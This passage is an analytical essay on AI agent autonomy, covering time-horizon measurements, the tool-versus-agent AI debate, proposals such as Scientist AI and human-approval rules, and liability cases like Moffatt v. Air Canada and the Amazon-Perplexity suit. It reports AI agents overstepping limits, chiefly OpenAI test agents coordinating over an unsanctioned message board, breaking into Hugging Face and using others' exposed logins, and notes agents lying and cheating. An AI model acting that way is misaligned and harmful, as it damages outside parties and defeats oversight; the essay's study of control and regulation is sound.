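*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurement, which had become unreliable above 16 hours because METR's old set contained too few long tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

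A 50% chance of success is not very reassuring to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. For example, if h were 40 hours and b were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 10 hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one accurately.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can act alone, which METR explicitly denies. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a horizon of one working week doesn't mean a week without supervision. A short horizon doesn't mean that an agent will stop early either, since an incompetent agent can run in a loop for days.

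The results also depend heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen, and that one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The uncertainty has usually been a factor of two in each direction, so an estimate of 40 hours could mean 20 to 80 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

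Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike the work in many jobs. The November update added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor judgment makes unsupervised work riskier, so a model that can finish a week's programming may still need someone to watch it.

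### How much people leave to agents at work

Records from real workplaces better show how often people step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

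A follow-up study in November came closer to counting how often people intervened. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and that the rest either failed or needed a person. Agents managed 79% of the jobs that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex programming jobs on the software that runs trained models.

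Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's records with forecasts based on METR's chart. One forecast implied that by September 2026 the best models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks 26.7 hours long. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work, which would be about 12 minutes. The figure for Google would be about 9 minutes. Naam also lists objections to the comparison, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has released much less data, may be far ahead.

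OpenAI found that its agents finish nearly half of the tasks that last a few hours but fail about one in five of those that would take a person 12 minutes. A task's length is therefore a poor guide to whether someone should supervise it. A manager who reviewed only the long tasks would miss many mistakes in the short ones.

OpenAI's research staff use 3.1 eight-hour "agent workdays" for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns that this does not make research three times faster, because the figure counts running time, not discoveries. It is more informative about supervision. Agents run for almost 25 hours for each eight-hour day a person works, so a researcher who spent the whole day watching one agent at a time would see only about a third of what the agents did. Researchers can read the results afterwards, and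 many steps don't matter, but at this rate nobody can approve each step as it happens.

### Paid work, and the steps nobody counts

Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests a broader range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often judges consider the result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a top score of 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

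That is a remarkable change in what a client could hand over to software. But a person wrote the brief for every project, so the index doesn't test whether a system would find work for itself. It also grades only the finished product, so an agent that got a good result using pictures it had no right to use might still pass.

The same problem affects all these measurements to some degree, because they mostly count successes. It also affected OpenAI's July test, where, according to Mollick, grading depended only on whether an answer was right, so a correct answer that a model got by breaking in would still have counted. An agent that fails at a project may still have deleted files or contacted strangers along the way. The scores therefore don't measure how much a model does that nobody chose, since a model can do a lot of this and score badly on all these tests, and one that scores well may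 have done only what its user would have approved.

Lists of incidents come closer to what a regulator needs to know. Astral Codex Ten reports that OpenAI's review of the break-in found a few other cases in which its models had used other people's publicly exposed login details. Nguyen and colleagues say that outside researchers and other companies have disclosed at least a dozen further security incidents involving OpenAI. To estimate how often agents do such things, a regulator would also need to know how many hours they ran without trouble and how many incidents nobody noticed.

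## Whether AI can be kept a tool by design

If AI agents sometimes take consequential steps that nobody chose, society could permit only systems that let people decide and act. The idea predates the language models it would now restrict. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about machines more intelligent than people. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one of his complaints, that the institute neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

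### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a driver to follow or ignore. In his description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best serve some goal, such as a short journey. A tool then displays that action, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can nearly always separate calculating an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky thought they could build even an extremely capable AI as a tool, and he expected that they would. Such a system would have no more reason to trick its user than Google Maps does.

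Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He accepted that a tool might be the best design but denied that it was obviously safe. One difficulty is that people often can't check a tool's suggestions. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason for it is a search through billions of possible move sequences. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. They could make the protein and test it, but many plans, such as a change to a country's banking rules, can't be tested safely.

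Asking for explanations that people can understand creates another problem, because the system then has to choose its words by some measure of success. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. A system that picks its answers by what people will do after reading them is acting through its readers, so a rule against carrying out plans wouldn't stop it, even if it only displays text.

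Yudkowsky also doubted that tools would be the default. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the software that prompts them for input and overlook the much larger amount that doesn't.

When *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 forum post, returned to the argument, Karnofsky's forecast looked fairly good because the leading chatbots could discuss almost any subject and did little except reply. Companies then put the same kind of model into prompt loops. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the two steps, but the safeguard is weak because anyone can join them again.

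### Removing one approval at a time

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect that people will join them. One is that waiting for approval costs time. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If h is the share of the total time that a person takes up, then however fast the software becomes,

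largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ h

If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each of a trading firm's decisions, faster software can therefore at most double the firm's speed. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software malfunctioned. Gwern finds the loss unsurprising because no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people approving trades.

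The pressure can work gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an online shop owner's coding assistant takes 10 minutes to make a change to the website. The owner spends another 15 minutes on each of four jobs: choosing the task, approving the assistant's commands, reading the finished code and releasing it to customers. The owner then gives up these jobs one by one.

| What the owner stops doing | The owner's reason | Time per change | Saving on the previous time |
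|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 70 minutes | |
| Allowing commands | The owner has never refused one | 55 minutes | 21% |
| Reading the code | Automatic tests catch most errors | 40 minutes | 27% |
| Releasing the change | The owner can undo a bad release | 25 minutes | 38% |
| Choosing the task | Customer complaints supply a list | 10 minutes | 60% |

The saving is 15 minutes in every row, but it is a growing share of the time that remains, so the temptation increases as the owner gets closer to having no control at all. A faster model adds to the temptation, because halving the assistant's working time cuts the total only from 70 minutes to 65 with all four jobs in place, but from 10 minutes to 5 with none of them. The owner ends up running an unsupervised agent without ever having decided to, and it is the same model that began as a tool.

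Gwern's other reason is that a system becomes more intelligent when it can choose its own actions. A medical trial that researchers can stop once the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients of a fixed-size trial. A program gains similarly if it can choose which data to learn from next, or which part of a question to give the most computation. A coding assistant that can run its code can use the error messages instead of guessing what went wrong. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so once it has learned when to do that, it should never do worse than a tool.

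This second argument is less of an obstacle to regulation than the argument about speed, because many of these choices affect nothing outside the computer. Deciding which paragraph to reread, for example, can't delete a customer's records. A law could leave such choices free and restrict actions that affect bank accounts or other people's systems. The shop's assistant could still run its code on an isolated copy of the website. But OpenAI's July test was also supposed to be isolated, so this compromise works only if the copy is actually isolated.

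### Separate services and missing properties

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services instead of one general agent. One service might translate documents and another design engine parts, each with a limited task and limited resources. He thought services could even automate AI research, so nobody would need a single system with long-term plans of its own.

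The industry has mostly done the opposite, training general models and giving each many jobs. A swarm of agents somewhat resembles Drexler's services, since each prompt loop can receive one small step, but the parts don't necessarily stay separate. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the management scholar Tom Davenport (2026) recounts that OpenAI meant the 1,200 agents in its July test to work individually. Instead, they communicated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. This doesn't refute Drexler's design, since OpenAI hadn't set out to build it, but it does suggest that anyone who relies on separation has to block the routes between the parts.

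Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would instead restrict a combination of properties. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants nobody to build one until its makers can guarantee that it is secure. Tools can have one or two of these properties. A driverless car is autonomous and intelligent but not general, AlphaFold is only intelligent, and OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 was intelligent and general but not autonomous. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre discusses his 2026 essay series, which adds proposals for liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

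A general model such as GPT-4 is hard to keep a tool by design, because a customer can put it in a prompt loop and add the autonomy that its developer left out. To prevent this, the law would have to control what customers connect general models to, or developers would have to sell models that are less general or less capable than they could make. Aguirre's approach suits specialised systems better. AlphaFold, for example, still only predicts the shapes of molecules when it runs in a loop.

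### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to build models that are not themselves agents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traces the misbehaviour of AI agents to their training. Models first learn to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals. The trial-and-error training that follows also rewards models for pursuing goals that nobody has spelled out, such as pleasing the people who rate their answers.

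In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it. The system's central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. It doesn't hold conversations or carry out tasks. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

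The first of two features meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals is how it treats its training data. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company announces that its product is safe, the data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the product is safe. The Predictor therefore learns to explain people's lies and goals instead of imitating them.

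The other feature is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then makes the prediction come true by playing badly. The Predictor's score depends only on how well it fits data that its makers fixed beforehand, so it can't improve that score by changing the world. This responds directly to Yudkowsky's example of the patient, where the trouble came from choosing words by their effect on the reader.

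An honest answer can still be dangerous, so a program around the Predictor checks each one before releasing it. Suppose someone asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The program then gets estimates of how likely serious harm would be if it released that figure and if it didn't. In LawZero's example, the risk from releasing the answer is 30%, which is far too high, so the program withholds it.

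Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the safety argument mathematically. They call a Predictor dangerous if it would make a specified harm too likely even behind this check, and prove that under certain assumptions

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of Predictors that fit the data about equally well, before training makes some more likely than others. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

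Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a difficult harmful plan would require many wrong safety estimates that fit together, and random errors rarely do. They argue that C is small because training doesn't reward any outcome in the world. They support both claims with arguments rather than measurements, so the bound is reassuring only if those arguments are right. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several Predictors. They specify what relabelling the training data must achieve, but they don't yet have a finished method for doing it. They also concede that a model might hold beliefs it never puts into words.

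Gwern's argument about intelligence applies here too. Scientist AI gives up trial-and-error training on real-world results, which is how agents learn much of what they can do. Nobody yet knows how much less capable this would make it. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hadn't decided what its eventual product would be. Nvidia donated computing power that month for training and testing the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

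They will first be used to monitor other companies' agents, including Anthropic's Claude, and block actions that look too risky. Bengio and colleagues also say that the Predictor could be part of an agent, with the actions proposed by ordinary code that auditors can read. So even if Scientist AI works as intended and the Predictor is a tool, the system around it might be an agent.

### Outlawing large swarms

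Davenport wants to outlaw large swarms of agents, which wouldn't require a new kind of AI. He has co-written a book about agents and doesn't oppose them in general, but he thinks they need human supervision and that people can supervise only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Besides the Hugging Face break-in, he lists attacks by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, and on Australian government websites. He quotes Google DeepMind researchers who consider ease of monitoring the most important condition for governing a shared resource. They hope agents will monitor one another, while Davenport wants people to do it.

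Davenport's limit of ten agents is a rough guess, but even an exact number would be hard to enforce. If a swarm is only a way of managing prompts, as Newport argues, it is unclear what counts as one agent. A company legally limited to ten agents could run ten loops that each work through thousands of prompts in turn. A limit on how many actions a system takes between human checks would be harder to evade and closer to Davenport's concern.

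Ownership complicates the count further. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents with different owners to routinely negotiate prices and make bookings with one another. If a hundred customers each send one agent to the same online market, nobody is running a swarm, but the agents may still affect one another in ways that no customer intended. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that safety will depend on the world that agents share. That suggests putting duties on whoever runs the market, who could require agents to identify their owners and could limit how fast they act.

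A ban would also have a downside. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If the work divided evenly, ten agents would have needed a thousand times as long. But OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had used data belonging to a researcher who was close to solving the problem without AI, so Davenport could reasonably cite the same project as a reason for the ban.

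### Compulsory human approval

A narrower law would allow any number of agents but require a person to approve certain actions, such as moving large sums, deleting records or releasing software to the public. The shop owner could then stop reading the code but would still have to approve each release. Competitors under the same law would face the same delay, so the owner would lose less by complying than by being careful alone. This is the main advantage of a law over voluntary caution, although rivals abroad wouldn't face the delay.

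The approver also has to actually review the action. Gwern points out that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, and that those who rely on it lose the skill to correct it, as drivers who follow GPS directions do. A system's summary of its own plan may also leave out the main drawback. Someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day may add delay but little safety. A useful rule would require the approver to see the action itself and to have the time and authority to refuse it. Inspectors could test this by slipping in bad requests, as airport authorities do when they send fake weapons through security.

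### Training a model to call itself a tool

Developers can also train models to describe themselves as mere tools with no internal states. David Dalrymple, who has directed research at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues in the Center for Humane Technology's *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself* that developers who do this are "actually training them to lie to us and lie to themselves". He thinks that models this capable have inevitably developed opinions of their own, though he doesn't claim they are sentient, and that training them to deny having opinions makes them less honest. He calls OpenAI's GPT-5.2 extremely deceptive in claiming to have no preferences, and thinks Anthropic's practice of giving Claude a written account of its character produces a more trustworthy model.

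Researchers can test part of this without settling whether a model has a mind. If they offer a model many pairs of tasks and it reliably picks the same kind, it has a preference in a minimal, behavioural sense, and a statement that it has none is misleading. Comparing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's can't show whether training a model to make that statement also makes it less honest about other things, because the two models differ in many other ways. Conversely, a model trained on descriptions of its feelings may describe feelings whether or not it has any.

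Dalrymple's objection doesn't count against Scientist AI or compulsory approval, because neither depends on what a model says about itself. But the objection gives regulators a reason not to accept a model's claim to be a tool as evidence that it is one. The accounts the model can open and the record of what it has done are better evidence.

### What a limit would define, and who would pay

A law that permitted only AI tools couldn't define a tool by its model, since the shop owner's assistant used the same model throughout. The law would have to describe the running system, including what the system can access, how much it may do before a person checks, and when several agents count as one system. It would also have to list the consequential actions that need a person's approval, because a ban on everything software does without approval would outlaw the computer that adjusts a car's fuel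 mix.

Requiring human approval would burden users first. Davenport himself concedes in an MIT Sloan article that keeping a person in the loop undermines the productivity that agents promise. If the shop makes 20 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to approve, the approvals take five hours. A large retailer can hire somebody to do that, but a sole owner may have to give up most of the changes. Developers would sell fewer agents, and customers might wait longer or pay more.

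Without a limit, some of the burden falls on people who never agreed to bear it. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and still had to deal with the break-in. Compulsory approval shifts part of that burden back to the companies that benefit from the agents. It is therefore easiest to justify for actions that can harm outsiders, and much harder to justify when an owner risks only their own website.

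## Who answers in law when an AI system does harm

Even a good rule on human approval won't prevent every harm. When an AI agent wastes a customer's money or breaks into somebody's server, a court may have to decide who pays. Judges usually start with a statute or doctrine that applies to a person, an employer, a product or an agent, rather than with the question of what AI is, and ask who or what fits the term. The companies in these cases tend to argue for whichever term would spare them liability.

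### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the underlying difficulty in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. He started from the common view that people are responsible for an act only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen its consequences. The operator of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions, and if the machine doesn't work as its manual describes, the manufacturer is to blame. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can pick up behaviour that its manufacturer couldn't have predicted and its operator can't correct in time. Neither seems to deserve the blame, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

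Most commercial language models don't keep learning in this way after release, but their developers still can't predict each step an AI agent will take. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) write that an agent's actions emerge from its training data, objectives, design and whatever it encounters while running, and that no single person controls all of these. They call an agent's failure "everyone's and no one's", but they also trace every such failure to human decisions, including the decision to give the agent its permissions.

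The gap is narrower in law than in morality, because the law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them. Someone who keeps a tiger must usually pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. An employer pays for many of its employees' mistakes, including ones no manager could have foreseen. The gap reappears where a rule requires proof of carelessness or intent. If a company took every reasonable precaution and its AI agent still caused a loss, a victim who has to prove carelessness gets nothing.

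### A chatbot as part of a website, and as a product

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel, as another page of its website explained. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the week and spent months trying to get the refund.

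In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline had to take reasonable care to ensure the whole website was accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

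The tribunal read the airline as claiming that its chatbot was a person, and people often retell the case that way, but the airline had barely made the argument. It would have been just as odd an argument about a human clerk, since companies normally answer for what their staff tell customers. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but Rivers's reasoning is hard to fault and doesn't depend on a theory of AI. It would help less in a case where the company had no correct answer of its own to compare with the chatbot's.

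OpenAI has used the opposite description, that AI is a tool, as a defence. In May 2026, the legal news service Mealey's reported the company's reply to an insurer suing it in Illinois (*OpenAI*, 2026). The insurer had been in a dispute with a person who was conducting a case without a lawyer, and it accused OpenAI of breaking up a settlement and practising law without a licence. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, not a person, and so can't practise law or have the knowledge that unlawful interference with a contract requires. This may well be true of ChatGPT, but the argument also shows that the tool view doesn't automatically make the maker responsible, because the maker can rely on the software's lack of knowledge to argue that nobody had the knowledge a legal wrong requires.

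A product defect claim avoids this problem because the victim doesn't have to show what anyone knew about the particular conversation. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company's Character.AI service lets people talk with invented personalities. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) recounts her allegation that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to take his own life. She also sued Google, which had a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the start-up.

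In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the product claims to continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The distinction matters because American law is reluctant to treat ideas and words as products. A publisher, for example, isn't usually liable for a defective product when a reader follows bad advice in a book. Under the judge's approach, a family can bring a product claim over a design that let a child spend months talking to the app, but not over a character's cruel remark.

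eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* credits the litigation with establishing that chatbot apps can be products. That is too strong. One trial judge had allowed a claim to go forward, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle before any jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. They didn't disclose the terms. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it.

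The lawsuits may have changed the product anyway. In October 2025, as the suits mounted, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, according to Fortune (2026). Public criticism probably contributed to the decision too. OpenAI was facing similar suits, and denied that its products were responsible for the death of one of the teenagers, Adam Raine.

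### When software takes over a decision

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications, and got none of them. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that anti-discrimination law could still apply to Workday as the employers' agent.

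Under the ruling, the agent is Workday itself, not its software, because employers had allegedly handed over part of their hiring to the company. Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* explains how Lin distinguished this from ordinary office software. An employer that keeps its candidates in a spreadsheet hasn't "delegated responsibility" to the spreadsheet's maker, whereas Workday's tools allegedly rejected some candidates and recommended others, as a recruiter does. Lin wrote that an artificial distinction between human and software decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024).

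Lin's distinction is useful because it depends on the job the software does, which a court can investigate, and not on how intelligent the software is. Even a very simple program that rejected everyone over 50 would perform a recruiter's function. The distinction is less clear in practice. If an employer sorts a spreadsheet by graduation year and reads only the top fifty rows, it is hard to say how much of the decision the software made.

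The case was still at an early stage in March 2026. Lin had let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, and KCCR Radio's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* gives March 7 as the deadline to join for those who had applied through Workday since September 2020. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, by the employment lawyer Heather Bussing, describes an order Lin issued on March 6. Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants challenge a policy for its unequal effects. She dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because nothing in the complaint suggested that the tools could detect either condition. She hadn't decided whether the tools discriminate against anyone, and Bussing expected the case to last for months or years.

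Another dispute concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, which has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

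Amazon won at first. On March 9, 2026, a trial judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judge reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity to enter the accounts, and that the customers' permission made no difference.

On August 4 the federal appeals court for the western United States cancelled that order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's central statement that, however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The hacking law punishes whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. Because the assistant isn't a person under that law, the judges identified the customer, at the customer's own computer, as the person using it. They also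 worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an AI agent.

This is the tool view in a binding court opinion, but the opinion is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a claim for damages. The opinion decides only who "accesses" a website under one statute, so it doesn't establish that users answer for everything an agent does.

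Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, comments there that the ruling may expose users to lawsuits. If the customer is the one who enters the store, Amazon might sue the customer, and the judges noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users. Goldman also expects courts to examine how much a provider helps its users. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers quickly buy scarce tickets, even though, as Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software themselves. A provider that helps enough may therefore become the responsible party, but nobody knows how much help that would take.

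That question now matters in the Amazon case, since Comet's assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user. FindLaw reports that on August 18 Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon lost again on September 10. Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals judges that its own servers contradicted. Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions Amazon's customers have accepted.

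### Stretching negligence and product law to cover agents

These courts managed with old legal categories. Maarten Herbosch (2025), in the Lawfare article *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks they can continue to do so with some adjustments. He treats liability as a system of incentives. A company may skip a safety measure that costs more than it expects to lose in lawsuits, so the law should make whoever can prevent accidents most cheaply pay for them.

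Herbosch would usually hold the developer of an AI agent liable, because the developer chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread the cost of harm through the price. But if a doctor who knows a program's error rate treats a patient relying only on its output, the doctor should be liable for any resulting harm. If developers were liable in such cases too, they might withhold tools that are imperfect but useful. A user's responsibility should grow with their ability to understand the risk, so a passenger in a driverless car would have very little.

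American law already has two ways to do most of this. Under negligence, the general rule, a victim must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, by which leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is what the precaution costs, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. The formula is hard to apply to AI agents because often nobody knows P. Victims also struggle to prove that a more careful developer would have prevented the harm, since even a well-made system makes mistakes.

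Herbosch suggests borrowing an approach from medical cases. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only some of the time, some courts award the patient the value of the lost chance. Suppose an agent's error costs someone $100,000, and there is a 30% chance that proper testing would have prevented it. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would award nothing, while a court that uses the lost-chance approach would award $30,000.

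Product liability, the other route, is stricter for manufacturing defects than for design defects. If a product leaves the factory with a flaw, such as a cracked brake disc, the manufacturer pays even if it was careful. If the design itself is at fault, the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. Courts are likely to treat most AI errors as design defects, since the errors come from training and not from a broken part. Herbosch would treat errors caused by poor training data as manufacturing defects, so that developers pay for them regardless of fault.

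That is a larger change than the word "adjustment" suggests. A court can recognise a cracked disc as defective by comparing it with the manufacturer's plans, but training data has no such plan, so lawyers would argue at length about whether it was flawed or merely incomplete. Herbosch also grants that more capable agents may require the law to focus more on the agent's own behaviour. His claim is about present agents, and for them his argument is stronger than the case for a wholly new legal regime.

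### When nobody is clearly the user

Anton Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, thinks this approach will fail as autonomy grows. Product rules assume that a developer sells something for a purpose and a person uses it for a purpose. The user is at fault for harm caused by misuse, and the developer for harm caused in normal use. Leicht expects agents that don't fit this division, including those that have gone rogue, serve many users at once, or have instructions too vague for them to count as acting on anyone's behalf. He writes that the more autonomous an agent is, the harder it is to effectively ascribe responsibility for its actions to someone else.

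Employment law is evidence against that last claim. Employees are far more autonomous than any program on the market, and companies routinely answer for them. The shared agent is a better example. If forty shops use one purchasing agent that plays their orders off against one another, and a supplier goes bankrupt as a result, no single shop gave the instruction that caused the damage. A court could still turn to the company that runs the agent, if it can be found and can pay.

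Leicht also has an objection that doesn't depend on autonomy: liability makes developers pay for harms without crediting them for benefits to everyone else. If a model tutors a million children well and helps one criminal, its developer gets no credit for the tutoring when the criminal's victim sues. Drawing on Dean Ball's case against strict liability, Leicht argues that developers who can't predict what their systems will do, and who must pay however careful they were, may decide not to release them. This is a serious argument against strict liability, but it has less force against negligence, under which a careful developer isn't liable. Herbosch shares the worry and thinks society should sometimes bear part of the risk.

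Leicht also points out that product regulation doesn't reach models that a company uses only internally. In OpenAI's July test, for example, Hugging Face was not a customer and the break-in did not come from a product on sale. A company in its position would have to claim negligence or trespass instead. Those claims don't require a sale, so the gap is in product rules and not in liability law as a whole. For these reasons and others, Leicht prefers policies aimed at the companies that build AI and the resources they use. Unlike lawsuits, such policies can apply before anyone is hurt.

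### Risky agents without intentions

The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose calling AI programs agents without attributing minds to them. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they observe that much of the law makes liability depend on intent. AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so companies that replace people with software could escape such rules, which is the danger in OpenAI's defence in Illinois.

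Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs act on behalf of the people and companies who design, deploy and use them, and that the law should judge the programs' behaviour by objective standards. Courts could ask what a reasonable person would have done, presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or make someone pay for harm regardless of the care taken. Courts already apply these standards to people when they can't or needn't establish what those people intended. The people and companies behind a program would then have to reduce its risks to a reasonable level.

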